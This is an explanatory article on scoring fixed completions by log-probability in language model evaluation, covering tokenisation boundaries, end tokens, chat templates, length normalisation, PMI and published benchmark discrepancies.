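# Scoring Fixed Completions by Log-Probability in Language Model Evaluation, and Reproducing the Scores

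## How a language model scores a text it did not write

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next. To generate text, the software picks a next piece, appends it, and repeats. The same probabilities can also be used to score text the model did not write. An evaluator writes a continuation beforehand, runs the model over it, and reads off how probable the model makes it. This continuation is called a *fixed completion*, and the text before it is the *context*. With two or more fixed completions for one context, the evaluator compares their scores and usually takes the highest-scoring one as the model's answer, or as the text the model favours. The terms log-probability scoring, log-likelihood scoring and likelihood ranking all refer to roughly this method.

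### From text to log-probabilities

The pieces, called *tokens*, are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks. They come from a fixed list, the vocabulary, which usually has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. A separate program, the tokeniser, cuts the text into tokens before the model processes it.

At each position in the text, the model outputs one number, called a *logit*, for every entry in the vocabulary. Logits can be any size and either sign, so they aren't probabilities. The *softmax* function converts them to probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit, then dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

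P(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If a toy vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by this sum gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

A *log-probability* is the natural logarithm of such a probability, and its unit is the nat. The three toy tokens have log-probabilities of −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. Each is the logit minus 2.41, the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials. Software uses this shortcut in a function called log-softmax. A log-probability is at most zero, which means certainty. A value of −0.69 means an even chance, and each decrease of one nat divides the probability by about 2.72.

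Most completions have more than one token, and the chain rule of probability gives the score of the whole. The probability of a sequence is the probability of its first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

log P(y | x) = Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the context and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the completion. The rule is exact. Each term conditions on the preceding tokens that the evaluator supplied, even where the model would have generated different ones. This is called *teacher forcing*. The name comes from training, where the supplied text is the training document.

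### One pass, step by step

Suppose the context is "The capital of Australia is" and the evaluator has written two completions, "Canberra." and "in the ACT." (the Australian Capital Territory), each with a space in front. The numbers and the division into tokens in this example are invented.

| | Completion A | Completion B |
|---|---|---|
| Text | " Canberra." | " in the ACT." |
| Length | 2 tokens, 10 bytes | 5 tokens, 12 bytes |
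| Log-probability of each token | −1.0, −1.0 | −1.6, −0.4, −0.5, −0.3, −0.2 |
| Total | −2.0 | −3.0 |
| Probability | about 0.135 | about 0.050 |

*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) sets out the calculation in four steps, which completion A illustrates.

1. The software joins context and completion and drops the last token. With five tokens of context and two of completion, six of the seven go in, everything up to "Canberra". The full stop stays out, because the output after it would concern an eighth token that nobody is asking about.
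2. The model runs once on the six tokens and returns six rows of logits. Each row concerns the token one place further on: the row at "The" holds the prediction for "capital", and the row at "is" holds the prediction for "Canberra".
3. The software throws away the first four rows, which only predict the rest of the context, and applies log-softmax to the last two.
4. In the first of those two rows it looks up the entry for "Canberra", in the second the entry for the full stop. It finds −1.0 and −1.0 and adds them.

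For completion B, the input is nine tokens long, the software again discards four rows, and the remaining five add up to −3.0. A therefore scores one nat higher than B, which makes it about 2.7 times as probable. The calculation does not check whether a completion is true, and here both are. B's total also includes three more tokens than A's, and each extra token can only lower it, so many evaluators divide by length before they compare.

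One pass is enough because the computation at each position can use only that position and the ones to its left (causal masking). The row at "is" therefore stays the same whatever follows it, and since all the tokens are there from the start, the model can compute every row at the same time. When generating text, a model can't compute the row after its next token until it has chosen that token. *From Understanding to Generation* (2025) counts one forward step for a fixed target, K steps for K candidates, and one step per token for generated text.

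Biderman and colleagues point out that the row at the end of the context already holds a log-probability for every token in the vocabulary. If the candidate answers are the letters A to D, and each is one token, a single pass therefore scores all four.

### No sampling, and no temperature

When a model generates text, its software chooses a token from each row, and settings control how. *Temperature* is a number that divides the logits before the softmax, making the choice more or less random. Other settings exclude unlikely tokens. In scoring, the evaluator has already fixed the tokens and looks up their probabilities under the plain softmax (a temperature of 1), so there are no sampling settings to choose and no random draw.

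The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), on training models with people's judgements, includes a short program that shows the difference between generating a text and scoring it. The program estimates how far a model in training has drifted from an earlier version. The model first generates a text token by token, which is the only step that involves sampling. Both versions then score that text, each with one forward pass, a log-softmax, a look-up of the log-probabilities of the tokens in the text, and a sum. The difference between the two sums is the estimate of the drift.

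*The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a benchmark of higher-level mathematics questions, says that scoring removes the need to extract an answer such as "(c)" from generated text and gives each option a deterministic score. The formula is deterministic, but in practice a computer can give the same completion slightly different totals. The paper also argues that scoring reduces the effect of the order in which the options appear. That seems too strong as a general claim. Order has no effect if the context omits the options, but if the context lists them, their order is part of what the model conditions on.

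An evaluator also can't tell from a score whether the model would have written the completion itself. Given only "The capital of Australia is", the model might have continued with "a" and described a planned city. The evaluator can use the same pass to check what greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, would have done. If every supplied token is the most probable entry in its row, greedy decoding would have produced exactly this completion.

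A model's benchmark result can differ greatly depending on whether it is measured by log-probability or by generated answers. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) compared the two methods on RedSage-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark. Gemma-4 got 86.6% by log-probability and 45.7% by generation, while Qwen3.6 got 59.2% by log-probability and 85.9% by generation. Because the gaps run in opposite directions, no fixed correction could convert one kind of result into the other.

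### Why evaluators restrict the answers

People mostly use language models to generate text, but generated answers are hard to grade. Biderman and colleagues trace this to what they call the Key Problem, which is that there are many ways to word the same idea. A model asked for Australia's capital could reply "Canberra", "It's Canberra" or "the city built as a compromise between Sydney and Melbourne", and a grader has to recognise all of these as correct. Expert readers can do this, but they are expensive and make mistakes. Automatic measures that count overlapping words are cheap but flawed. The best available tools for telling whether two sentences mean the same thing are themselves language models, the same kind of system being tested.

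If the evaluator supplies a short list of possible answers and knows which is right, nobody has to interpret a free-form reply. Biderman and colleagues say this sidesteps the problem, but they acknowledge that generated answers are probably a better guide to how a model performs in real use. Log-probabilities are useful for small or weak models, and for *base models*, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained to follow instructions. Such a model may give the right answer a high probability long before it can write a usable reply.

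The same paper is the formal introduction to the Language Model Evaluation Harness, or lm-eval, an open-source library that the research group EleutherAI has used since 2021 and that has become the common implementation of the method. A task in the harness is a small file that names a dataset and describes how to turn each row into a context and, for multiple choice, a list of options. The harness converts these into requests, and a model has to be able to answer three kinds:

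| Request | What goes in | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| loglikelihood | a context and a continuation | the continuation's total log-probability, and whether greedy decoding would have produced it |
| loglikelihood_rolling | one text, with no split | the log-probability of the whole text |
| generate_until | a context and generation settings | text, up to a stop sequence |

lm-evaluation-harness' *Concepts & Architecture* explains that a multiple-choice question becomes a set of loglikelihood requests, one for each option, so it needs no request type of its own. The rolling request is used to compute *perplexity*, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, which is a standard measure of how well a model predicts ordinary text. The harness' programmer's guide, *Custom Model Backend*, includes a small diagram of the shift by one position, with the last token deleted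 and the context's rows "tossed out".

Restricting the answer space saves work for whoever writes the task. According to lm-evaluation-harness' *Scoring & Metrics*, multiple-choice tasks automatically get two metrics, accuracy on the raw totals and accuracy on the length-normalised totals. Generation tasks have no default metric, so the task writer has to decide what counts as a match.

### Where the method is in use

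This kind of scoring is used mainly for multiple-choice benchmarks, which come in two common formats that *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) calls cloze and lettered. In the cloze format, the context holds only the question, and the evaluator scores the full text of each option as a continuation. In the lettered format, the context lists all the options, and the evaluator scores only the letters. *PalmX 2025* (2025), a shared task on Arabic and Islamic culture, used the lettered format so that answer length could not bias the result. The choice of format can greatly change a model's score. Biderman and colleagues tested GPT-NeoX-20B, an open base model, on the easy part of ARC, a science benchmark. The model scored 72.4% in the cloze format and 26.5% in the lettered one, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

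Linguists and psychologists use minimal pairs, two sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". The evaluator scores both and checks which is more probable. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, describes related tests built on *surprisal*, the negative log-probability of a token. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to factual knowledge in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*. They had a model rewrite each of 88,910 multiple-choice questions as a set of statements, one per option, and checked whether the true statement had the lowest perplexity.

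The comparison also works for whole responses. An evaluator might write one reply that agrees with a user's mistake and one that corrects it, and measure which a model makes more probable. An evaluator can also keep the completion the same and change the context. *Beyond Representational Similarity* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) does this to detect plagiarism. It scores a suspicious document twice, with and without a possible source in the context, and takes the difference in nats. Because the totals are sums over tokens, the difference can also be split by token to show which passages the source made easier to predict.

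During *pretraining*, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict raw text, developers need to know early on which of several training datasets is working, before any model can hold a conversation. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) compared ways of measuring this on 26 small models, each trained on 100 billion tokens of Norwegian, Finnish, French or Spanish. They looked for scores that rise with training, are clearly above chance and rank the models consistently. For models of this size, the cloze format did best, with the probability of the correct answer as the metric. Accuracy is less sensitive because the probability of the correct answer can rise for weeks without changing it, until that answer becomes more probable than the others.

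Bondielli and colleagues name likelihood-based evaluation as one of the two dominant paradigms in current practice, along with prompting the model for an answer. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, found multiple-choice items in 40.0% of them and free responses in 46.4%, but evaluators can use either method with multiple-choice items, so the share of benchmarks that rely on log-probabilities remains unknown.

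The method seems well established in open pretraining work. *OPEN-1B* (2026), a fully auditable training run, tested its base model on most of its standard tasks in both the cloze and the lettered format and reported the better result. *Olmo 3* (2025) has a suite of tests for making early, low-compute decisions about models with under a billion parameters. Its wider collection includes programming problems in 17 languages, scored in bits per byte, a log-probability measure that doesn't depend on the tokeniser.

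Log-probability scoring has become less common in comparisons that include commercial models. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, describes log-probabilities as the historical standard for multiple choice but uses generated answers instead. Several of the commercial models it lists don't return log-probabilities, and the paper also cites biases from tokenisation and length normalisation. It acknowledges that generated answers may conflate what a model knows with how well it follows instructions. The cybersecurity comparison could test GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 only by generation, because their providers' interfaces did not supply the token log-probabilities.

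## Which tokens are scored

A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, and the same string can usually be divided into tokens in more than one way. Many vocabularies have separate entries for "Paris" with a leading space, "Paris" without one, and fragments such as "Par" and "is". Each token sequence has its own probability, so the probability of the completion "Paris" is undefined until the evaluator specifies the exact tokens, including those before and after the word that readers don't see.

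*How to Compute the Probability of a Word* (Pimentel and Meister, 2024) uses the example of a tokeniser that always splits "probability" into "prob" and "ability". The tokens "p", "r", "o", "b" and so on spell the same word, but the tokeniser never produces that sequence, so an ideal model would give it a probability of zero. A real model gives it some probability because the softmax never outputs exactly zero. The exact probability of a string is therefore the sum of the probabilities of all the token sequences that spell it. Most evaluators score only the sequence that the tokeniser produces, which is probably harmless in the middle of an ordinary sentence but less so where the context ends and the completion starts.

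### The boundary between context and completion

An evaluator has two strings and needs one list of tokens. They can encode the strings apart and join the two lists, or join the strings and encode the result once. Biderman and colleagues warn that most widely used tokenisers don't guarantee the same tokens both ways. Take the text "Answer: Paris" and a tokeniser that attaches each space to the word after it:

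| Context | Completion | Tokens when encoded apart | Scored token |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer:" | " Paris" | "Answer", ":", " Paris" | " Paris" |
| "Answer: " | "Paris" | "Answer", ":", " ", "Paris" | "Paris" |

Both rows spell the same text, but in the second row the model has to predict "Paris" after a token that is only a space. The resulting number is still a valid probability, though this token sequence was rare in the model's training text, where the space before a word nearly always belonged to the word's own token.

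The evaluation harness avoids this in four steps:

1. It removes any whitespace from the end of the context and puts it at the front of the completion.
2. It encodes context and completion together, as one string.
3. It encodes the context alone and counts the tokens.
4. It skips that many tokens in the joint encoding and scores the rest.

The first step turns "Answer: " and "Paris" into "Answer:" and " Paris". The joint encoding has three tokens and the context has two, which leaves " Paris" to score. Both ways of writing the task now give the same result. Biderman and colleagues say that the harness's own tasks have no trailing whitespace in the context, so the first step mostly protects people who write new tasks.

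Counting tokens can still go wrong if a single token straddles the boundary. Suppose the context is "I was a mat", the completion is "ron", and the vocabulary has an entry for " matron". The joint encoding and the context alone both have four tokens, so nothing remains to score. This example is contrived, but similar cases can occur in languages written without spaces, or where a tokeniser merges the context's last punctuation mark with the character after it. *JET* (Ding, 2026), a system that chooses among supplied answers on consumer hardware, keeps a token boundary at the end of the context. This prevents straddling, but the model may receive a sequence that the tokeniser would not have produced from the whole text.

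*Mind the Gap* (2025) measured how much it matters whether the space before the answer letter is part of the prompt or part of the scored token. It tested 15 open models in the lettered format on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, with a prompt that ended in "Answer:". The scored token was a bare letter such as "D" in the first case and " D" in the second. Llama 3.1's vocabulary lists these as separate entries, 35 and 423.

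All 15 models scored higher when the space was part of the letter's token, by 0.1 to 2.5 percentage points, and the gain was statistically significant for 13 of them. The top model also changed. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct led Qwen 2.5 72B by 82.3% to 81.9% with the bare letter, but Qwen led by 83.2% to 82.6% with the space attached. On HellaSwag, which tests choosing a sensible ending for a passage, Qwen 2.5 72B gained more than 11%. The effect disappeared when Llama 3.1 8B was tested with numbers as option labels. The tokeniser always splits " 1" into a space and a "1", so the two conditions were identical, which is good evidence that the token itself caused the difference.

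*Mind the Gap* recommends attaching the space to the letter. Its stronger argument is that a tokeniser given the whole string "Answer: D" produces the token " D". The paper also finds that attaching the space raises accuracy and, for most models, makes the probabilities match the actual rate of correct answers more closely, though a higher score isn't by itself a reason to prefer a measurement.

### The end of a word

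Attaching spaces to the front of words causes a different problem, because a token then doesn't mark where its word ends. The token " mat" starts a new word, but the text might continue with "ron", making the word "matron".

Oh and Schuler (2024), in *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound*, compare "mat" and "matron" after the context "I was a". Suppose, with invented numbers, that " mat" has a probability of 0.010 there and that "ron" follows it with a probability of 0.90. "Mat" then scores 0.010 and "matron" scores 0.009. "Matron" can't score higher than "mat" under any model, because multiplying by another token's probability can't raise the product. The two scores add up to 0.019, although both words begin with a token whose probability is only 0.010. Oh and Schuler prove that word probabilities computed this way can sum to more than one.

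Pimentel and Meister and Oh and Schuler arrived at the same correction at about the same time:

P(word | context) = P(word's tokens | context) × P(new word next | context, word) / P(new word next | context)

"P(new word next)" is the sum of the probabilities of all vocabulary entries that start a new word. The numerator includes the probability that the word ends where the evaluator says it does. The denominator removes the probability of the space before the word, which belongs to the end of the previous word. If a new word follows " mat" with a probability of 0.05 and "matron" with 0.95, and the denominator is close to 1, the corrected values are 0.0005 for "mat" and about 0.0086 for "matron", which makes "matron" about 17 times as probable. Tokenisers that mark the ends of words need no correction.

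In a longer completion, most of these factors cancel because each word's numerator is the next word's denominator. Only the first denominator and the last numerator remain, and completions that share a context also share the first denominator. The correction therefore matters most for one-word answers and for scores of single words. It needs no second pass through the model, but the evaluator has to include the completion's last token in the input, which the harness normally drops. Oh and Schuler count only tokens with a leading space as new words. For short answers, it makes sense to also count a full stop, a line break or the end of the text.

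The correction's effect on linguistic research looks modest so far. Pimentel and Meister repeated two earlier analyses and got significantly different measurements but the same conclusions. Oh and Schuler found that corrected values predicted human reading times less well, while Pimentel and Meister found small improvements on the same two datasets. Oh and Schuler suspect that the disagreement comes from the teams' different statistical models.

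### The start and end of a response

A model stops generating by producing an end-of-text token, or an end-of-turn token in a chat. The score is the probability that a response begins with the completion, unless the evaluator scores this token too, in which case it is the probability that the completion is the whole response.

Whether the end token is scored can change which of two completions ranks higher. Suppose a chat model starts its reply with "Yes" with probability 0.30 but then stops only 2% of the time, and produces "No, it does not." with probability 0.05 and then stops 80% of the time. "Yes" is more probable without the end token (0.30 against 0.05), but "No, it does not." is more probable with it (0.040 against 0.006). Without the end token, "New York" always scores at least as high as "New York City", provided that the longer answer's tokens start with the shorter one's.

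*Likelihood Is Not Authorship* (Amin, Lu and Yin, 2026) includes the end-of-text token. Its score measures how much a prompt helps a model predict a finished article, and the article's end is part of what the model predicts. Ding leaves out end-of-turn tokens, and the harness's calculation adds none. Including the end token seems right when comparing complete chat replies, and leaving it out is reasonable for an opening phrase or a quiz option, but anyone publishing a score should say whether it includes the token.

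The first token of a text has no earlier position to predict it from, so many models use a beginning-of-sequence token before it. Amin and colleagues need one because their method also scores each article without its prompt. Three of their seven models, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.8-27B and GLM-5.2, define no such token, so the researchers used the end-of-text token instead. Software can also insert special tokens that the prompt already contains, which changes the context and can change the scores. Amin and colleagues switched off automatic insertion for GLM-5.2 for this reason.

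Chat models use a *chat template*, the fixed markup that turns a list of messages into one token sequence. The completion goes directly after the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Everything before the completion is context, including any system message, such as the "You are a helpful assistant." that Amin and colleagues used. The template can affect the completion's first token. Many templates put a line break before the reply, so the natural first token is "Canberra" without a leading space, whereas after "Answer:" it is " Canberra" with one.

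Templates for reasoning models may open a reasoning block before the answer. If the evaluator puts "Canberra" right after the opening marker, the score is the probability that the *reasoning* starts with "Canberra", which may be tiny even if the model would eventually give that answer. Amin and colleagues turn optional reasoning off. Ding does the same in the main tests, but JET can also generate the reasoning once and freeze it into the context for every candidate. The scores are then fixed given that reasoning, but generating the reasoning reintroduces sampling.

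Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, had to settle most of these questions in one study. It compares six open base models with their post-trained versions, the ones their developers trained further to act as assistants. The task was to judge whether a German text came from a person or an AI, and the two answers were "Mensch" (human) and "KI" (AI). Laubrock made these choices:

- Where a template opened a reasoning block, he closed it empty, so that the next word was the answer.
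- For each answer, he added up the probabilities of the spellings with and without a leading space.
- He included the probability that the word ended there, following Pimentel and Meister. This matters for "Mensch", which is also the start of "Menschen".
- He subtracted the log-probability of "Mensch" from that of "KI", and averaged the result over both orders of the options in the question.

The sum over spellings uses probabilities, not log-probabilities. If "KI" has probability 0.20 and " KI" has 0.05, the answer has probability 0.25, or a log-probability of −1.39. Laubrock found that post-training made the answers worse, on average, at separating human from AI texts. If he had scored only one spelling, a shift in probability from " KI" to "KI" could have looked like a change in the model's judgement. He also compared each pair of models on the same plain prompt, and treated comparisons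 between a plain prompt and a chat template as confounded. Because the reasoning block was closed, the result describes only how these models answer without reasoning.

### Letter or full text

In a multiple-choice test, the evaluator can score an option's letter or its full text. If the letter is scored, the model has to connect each letter with its option. Scoring the full text removes that step but makes the score depend on the option's wording. Ding scores the full text and points out that two options with identical text then always tie.

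Biderman and colleagues compared the two on five models that are now old. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Model | ARC Challenge, full text | ARC Challenge, letter | MMLU, full text | MMLU, letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 38.0 | 26.6 | 27.6 | 24.5 |
| Falcon-7B | 40.2 | 25.9 | 29.1 | 25.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | 43.5 | 42.8 | 39.8 | 41.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.1 | 72.4 | 48.3 | 58.6 |
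| Mixtral-8x7B | 56.7 | 81.3 | 59.7 | 67.1 |

On ARC Challenge, the harder part of the science benchmark, the cloze and lettered formats differed in both the prompt and the scored strings. On MMLU, both versions listed the options with their letters, and only the scored strings differed. That difference alone changed Mistral-7B's score by 10 points. The two weakest models did better when the full text was scored and fell to about chance level with letters, while the two strongest did better with letters.

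The choice between scoring an option's letter and scoring its full text contributed to a well-known confusion in 2023. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and ran a public ranking called the Open LLM Leaderboard, compared three implementations of MMLU: the benchmark's original code, the evaluation harness, and HELM, another evaluation framework. The same LLaMA model got widely different scores from the three, and the order of the models on the leaderboard changed too. The original code scored letters, whereas versions of the harness before 0.4.0 scored the full text of the options. Averaging could also cause disagreement, since Biderman and colleagues say that averaging over all questions, instead of over the 57 subject scores, shifts MMLU results by several points.

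They also suspect that the Mistral and Llama developers used letter prompts for their published ARC results without documenting it. Of the prompts they tried, only letter prompts gave scores consistent with the published ones.

### Checking the token IDs

An evaluator who runs the model locally can print the token list. When the model runs on someone else's server, the provider's software may apply the chat template and tokeniser without showing the evaluator the result. Amin and colleagues checked the tokens for the three models they used through outside endpoints. They pinned the tokeniser and chat template by recording one exact revision of each and using only that. They then requested log-probabilities for the text they had sent and compared every returned token ID (the token's number in the vocabulary) with the ID from the pinned tokeniser. The endpoints also had to generate one new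 token per request, which the researchers excluded from the score.

Comparing token IDs can reveal a doubled beginning-of-sequence token, an altered system message or a space on the wrong side of the boundary. Comparing printed text is less reliable because "D" and " D" look the same once software trims the spaces, though their IDs, 35 and 423, differ. But matching IDs don't show which model produced the probabilities, and none of the three endpoints disclosed which revision of the weights it was running.

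## How token scores become a choice between completions

To compare two completions, the evaluator has to combine each one's token log-probabilities into a single number, and the rule used can change which completion ranks higher. In the example about Australia's capital, two common rules rank " Canberra." higher and two others rank " in the ACT." higher, given the same model output.

### Four scoring rules

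L(y) is the total log-probability of completion y after the context, and L₀(y) is the total when the context leaves out the question. The values of L₀ here, −4 and −9, are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Rule | Formula | " Canberra." | " in the ACT." | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | L(y) | −2.0 | −3.0 | Canberra |
| Mean per token | L(y) / tokens | −2.0 / 2 = −1.0 | −3.0 / 5 = −0.6 | in the ACT |
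| Mean per byte | L(y) / bytes | −2.0 / 10 = −0.20 | −3.0 / 12 = −0.25 | Canberra |
| Pointwise mutual information | L(y) − L₀(y) | −2 + 4 = +2 | −3 + 9 = +6 | in the ACT |

The total is the only one of the four that is the logarithm of an actual probability, the probability that a response sampled from the model starts with exactly this text. It is the right rule for an evaluator who cares about the exact text. It causes problems when the text stands in for something broader, such as a belief about which city is the capital, because the total also depends on how long and how unusual the wording is.

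Two completions have the same mean log-probability per token if their tokens are equally predictable on average. Raising e to the power of this mean gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is about 0.37 for " Canberra." and 0.55 for " in the ACT." *LUMOS* (2026), which traces what models know back to their training data, reports the geometric mean as its measure of how strongly a model favours an answer.

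The mean per token depends on the tokeniser, so two models can assign the same probability to every string and still get different results. If another model gave " in the ACT." the same total of −3.0 but its tokeniser cut the text into three tokens, the mean would be −1.0 and the two completions would tie. In a blog post on these rules, EleutherAI gives this dependence as the reason its evaluation harness doesn't report per-token scores.

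Dividing by bytes avoids this, since the number of bytes is a property of the text. The rule assumes that log-probability should fall in proportion to written length, which is only roughly true because a long but common word may be a single, easily predicted token.

Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, measures how much the question raises the probability of the completion. In the example, the question makes " Canberra." about 7 times as probable (e²) and " in the ACT." about 400 times as probable (e⁶). Using PMI assumes that a completion's probability without the question should be factored out of its score. To measure that probability, the evaluator has to choose a prompt that omits the question. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) uses the bare prompt "Answer:". PMI therefore needs a second pass for each completion, while the other three rules need only the one set of log-probabilities.

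PMI has a second reading that comes from Bayes' rule. For any joint distribution over questions and answers,

log P(y | x) − log P(y) = log P(x | y) − log P(x)

The last term is the same for every completion, so PMI ranks completions by how probable they would make the question. This helps explain the large gain for " in the ACT.", a phrase that hardly ever comes up except in connection with Australia. The equation holds only approximately for a language model, because its probabilities after "Answer:" aren't guaranteed to be consistent with those after a full question.

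PMI can also give the highest score to a completion that the model would almost never generate. If adding the question raises a completion's log-probability from −30 to −20, its PMI score is +10, higher than that of either answer about Canberra, but its probability is still only about two in a billion.

### Length bias

Total log-probability favours short completions, since each extra token can only lower the total. A two-token answer at −3 per token totals −6, while a twenty-token answer at −0.5 per token totals −10, so the short answer is chosen even though each of its tokens was much harder to predict. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* uses length-normalised scores for this reason and gives "(0,0)" as an example of the short options that totals would favour.

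Dividing by length often goes too far the other way. The first few words of an answer usually settle what it will say, and the rest follows more or less predictably. The running totals of " in the ACT." show the effect:

| Tokens counted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | −1.6 | −2.0 | −2.5 | −2.8 | −3.0 |
| Mean per token | −1.6 | −1.0 | −0.83 | −0.70 | −0.60 |

The total falls with each token, and the mean rises. By the mean, the completion improves simply because it goes on.

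A small model of the total accounts for both biases. Suppose that an answer costs a fixed amount c for its content, plus an amount s for each of its n tokens:

L = c + s × n, so L / n = c / n + s

With c = −2 and s = −0.3, a two-token answer has a total of −2.6 and a ten-token answer has a total of −5.0, so the short answer scores higher. Their means are −1.3 and −0.5, so the long answer scores higher by the mean, even though the content term c is the same for both. The total is independent of length only if s is zero, and the mean only if c is zero. Subtracting s × n from the total would leave exactly c, but the evaluator would first need to know s.

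Oostermeijer (2026), in *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias*, accepted at ICML, found that in practice total log-probabilities tend to penalise longer answers, while dividing by length often over-corrects, favouring them. The paper also works out when each rule is appropriate and how its bias depends on the distribution of completion lengths. Either rule should therefore introduce little bias when a benchmark's options have similar lengths.

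Oostermeijer's alternative, *Bayesian accuracy*, starts from an explicit prior over answer length, which gives the probability of each length before anyone looks at the answers. The rule combines this prior with the model's scores to compute each candidate's posterior probability, which removes linear length effects, the kind represented by s × n above. Unlike PMI, it needs no additional forward passes. Across the benchmarks and numbers of worked examples that Oostermeijer tested, it consistently showed less length bias than either the total or the length-normalised score.

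That is a good reason to try the rule, but an evaluator might want more than low length bias. A rule with no length bias could still pick wrong answers because their wording is common. The choice of prior can also affect the result, so evaluators who use the rule should publish the prior with their scores.

An evaluator who writes the completions can avoid much of the problem by making them equally long. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026), which tests whether models can report the numerical precision they run at, gives all candidate answers the same format and token length (such as "16-bit") and compares their total log-probabilities. When token counts are equal, the total and the mean per token give the same ranking. The evaluator still needs to check the counts for every tokeniser, though, and one phrase may be more common than another of the same length.

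Scoring only the option's letter also makes every completion equally long, but the full options are still in the prompt, where their length can influence the model. In *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas (2026) tested this on models that read images and text by writing long and short versions of the options for image questions. When asked to pick the right description of a bird, GPT-4o was correct 71.2% of the time with four long options. Its accuracy fell to 45.2% when only the correct option was short, and rose to 92.8% when only the correct option was long.

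Here the bias favours long options, whereas summing log-probabilities favours short ones. Atabuzzaman and colleagues also found it in the letter probabilities. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave a probability of 0.65 to the letter of a long wrong option and 0.31 to the letter of the short correct one. Some of GPT-4o's gain may be legitimate, since a longer correct description contains more details to check against the picture. But a lack of detail can't explain why its accuracy fell so far when the correct option was short, because it still got 62.8% when all four options were short.

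### Surface form competition

Even completions of equal length can be hard to compare, because the model divides its probability among all the ways of wording an answer. Holtzman and colleagues named this *surface form competition* in 2021. Gu and colleagues illustrate it with the option "Whirlpool bath", which a model is less likely to produce than "Bathtub".

Suppose a question asks where someone could soak in warm water, and the options are "whirlpool bath" and "puddle". In this invented example, the model gives "bathtub" a probability of 0.50, "bath" 0.20, "puddle" 0.010 and "whirlpool bath" 0.004. The model puts at least 70% of its probability on some kind of bath, but "puddle" has the higher total score of the two options because most of that probability is on "bathtub" and "bath", which the evaluator didn't offer.

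PMI would probably correct this case. Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.00001 after "Answer:" alone and "puddle" has 0.0005. Adding the question raises these probabilities by factors of 400 and 20, which gives PMI scores of +6.0 and +3.0, so "whirlpool bath" scores higher. PMI doesn't add back the probability that went to "bathtub". The method relies on the assumption that a rare wording is about as rare with the question as without it, so dividing one probability by the other cancels the rarity.

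A more direct approach is to list several wordings of each answer and add up their probabilities, as Laubrock did for spellings with and without a leading space. This works well for short labels, but longer answers have too many possible wordings to list, and an answer with ten listed wordings has an advantage over an answer with two. Alternatively, the evaluator can list the options without letters in the context and score their full text, a hybrid format that Qian and colleagues include in their tests. The scores are then conditioned on a list that includes "whirlpool bath" but not "bathtub".

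The two completions about Canberra are both correct, but they also split probability with each other and with many other correct wordings, such as "the city of Canberra". The gap between their two scores therefore reflects which wording the model is more likely to produce, not whether it can identify the capital.

Other researchers have tried to isolate the question's effect on the scores or to remove a model's response biases. Cho et al. (2026), in *Choices Speak Louder than Questions*, found that both total and length-normalised scores are vulnerable to superficial features of the options. They propose a score called Normalized Probability Shift by the Question, which stayed stable when they modified the options. *RBCorr* (2026) uses log-probabilities to correct response biases, such as a model's tendency to prefer one label whatever the question. The correction maintained or increased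 accuracy, but the log-probabilities were highly specific to the model, dataset and prompt format, so an offset estimated in one set-up is unlikely to fit another.

### From GPT-3 to OLMES

Evaluators have used different rules since the method became popular. According to EleutherAI's post, OpenAI used the mean log-probability per token for most tasks with its 2020 model, GPT-3. For ARC, OpenBookQA and RACE, three sets of science and reading questions, it subtracted the unconditional log-probability instead. EleutherAI found no justification for treating these tasks differently except that it improved the results. Biderman and colleagues describe the usual practice for GPT-3 slightly differently, as alternating between per-token means and raw totals. The Llama developers later divided the total log-probability by the number of characters by default, with exceptions for selected datasets.

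Published scores for the same model could therefore differ by several points. Gu and colleagues compiled ARC Challenge results in which Falcon-7B scored 42.4% in the Llama 2 paper and 47.5% in the paper on OLMo, another open model. Both papers used the cloze format without worked examples, but the lower score came from dividing log-probabilities by character count and the higher one from PMI. MPT-7B went from 42.6% to 46.5% between the same two papers. The difference in normalization may not explain the whole gap, because the prompts could also have differed.

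Gu and colleagues, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI, proposed OLMES, the Open Language Model Evaluation Standard, to settle such choices in advance. They tested the total, the mean per token, the mean per character and PMI on 15 base models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. They then fixed one rule for each of ten tasks in the cloze format:

| Rule | Tasks | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
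| PMI | ARC Challenge, CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA | options often contain words that models rarely generate |
| Mean per character | ARC Easy, HellaSwag, PIQA, Social IQa, MMLU | generally the highest scores, with no second pass |
| Total | BoolQ, WinoGrande | options of one token each, or the same continuation after different contexts |

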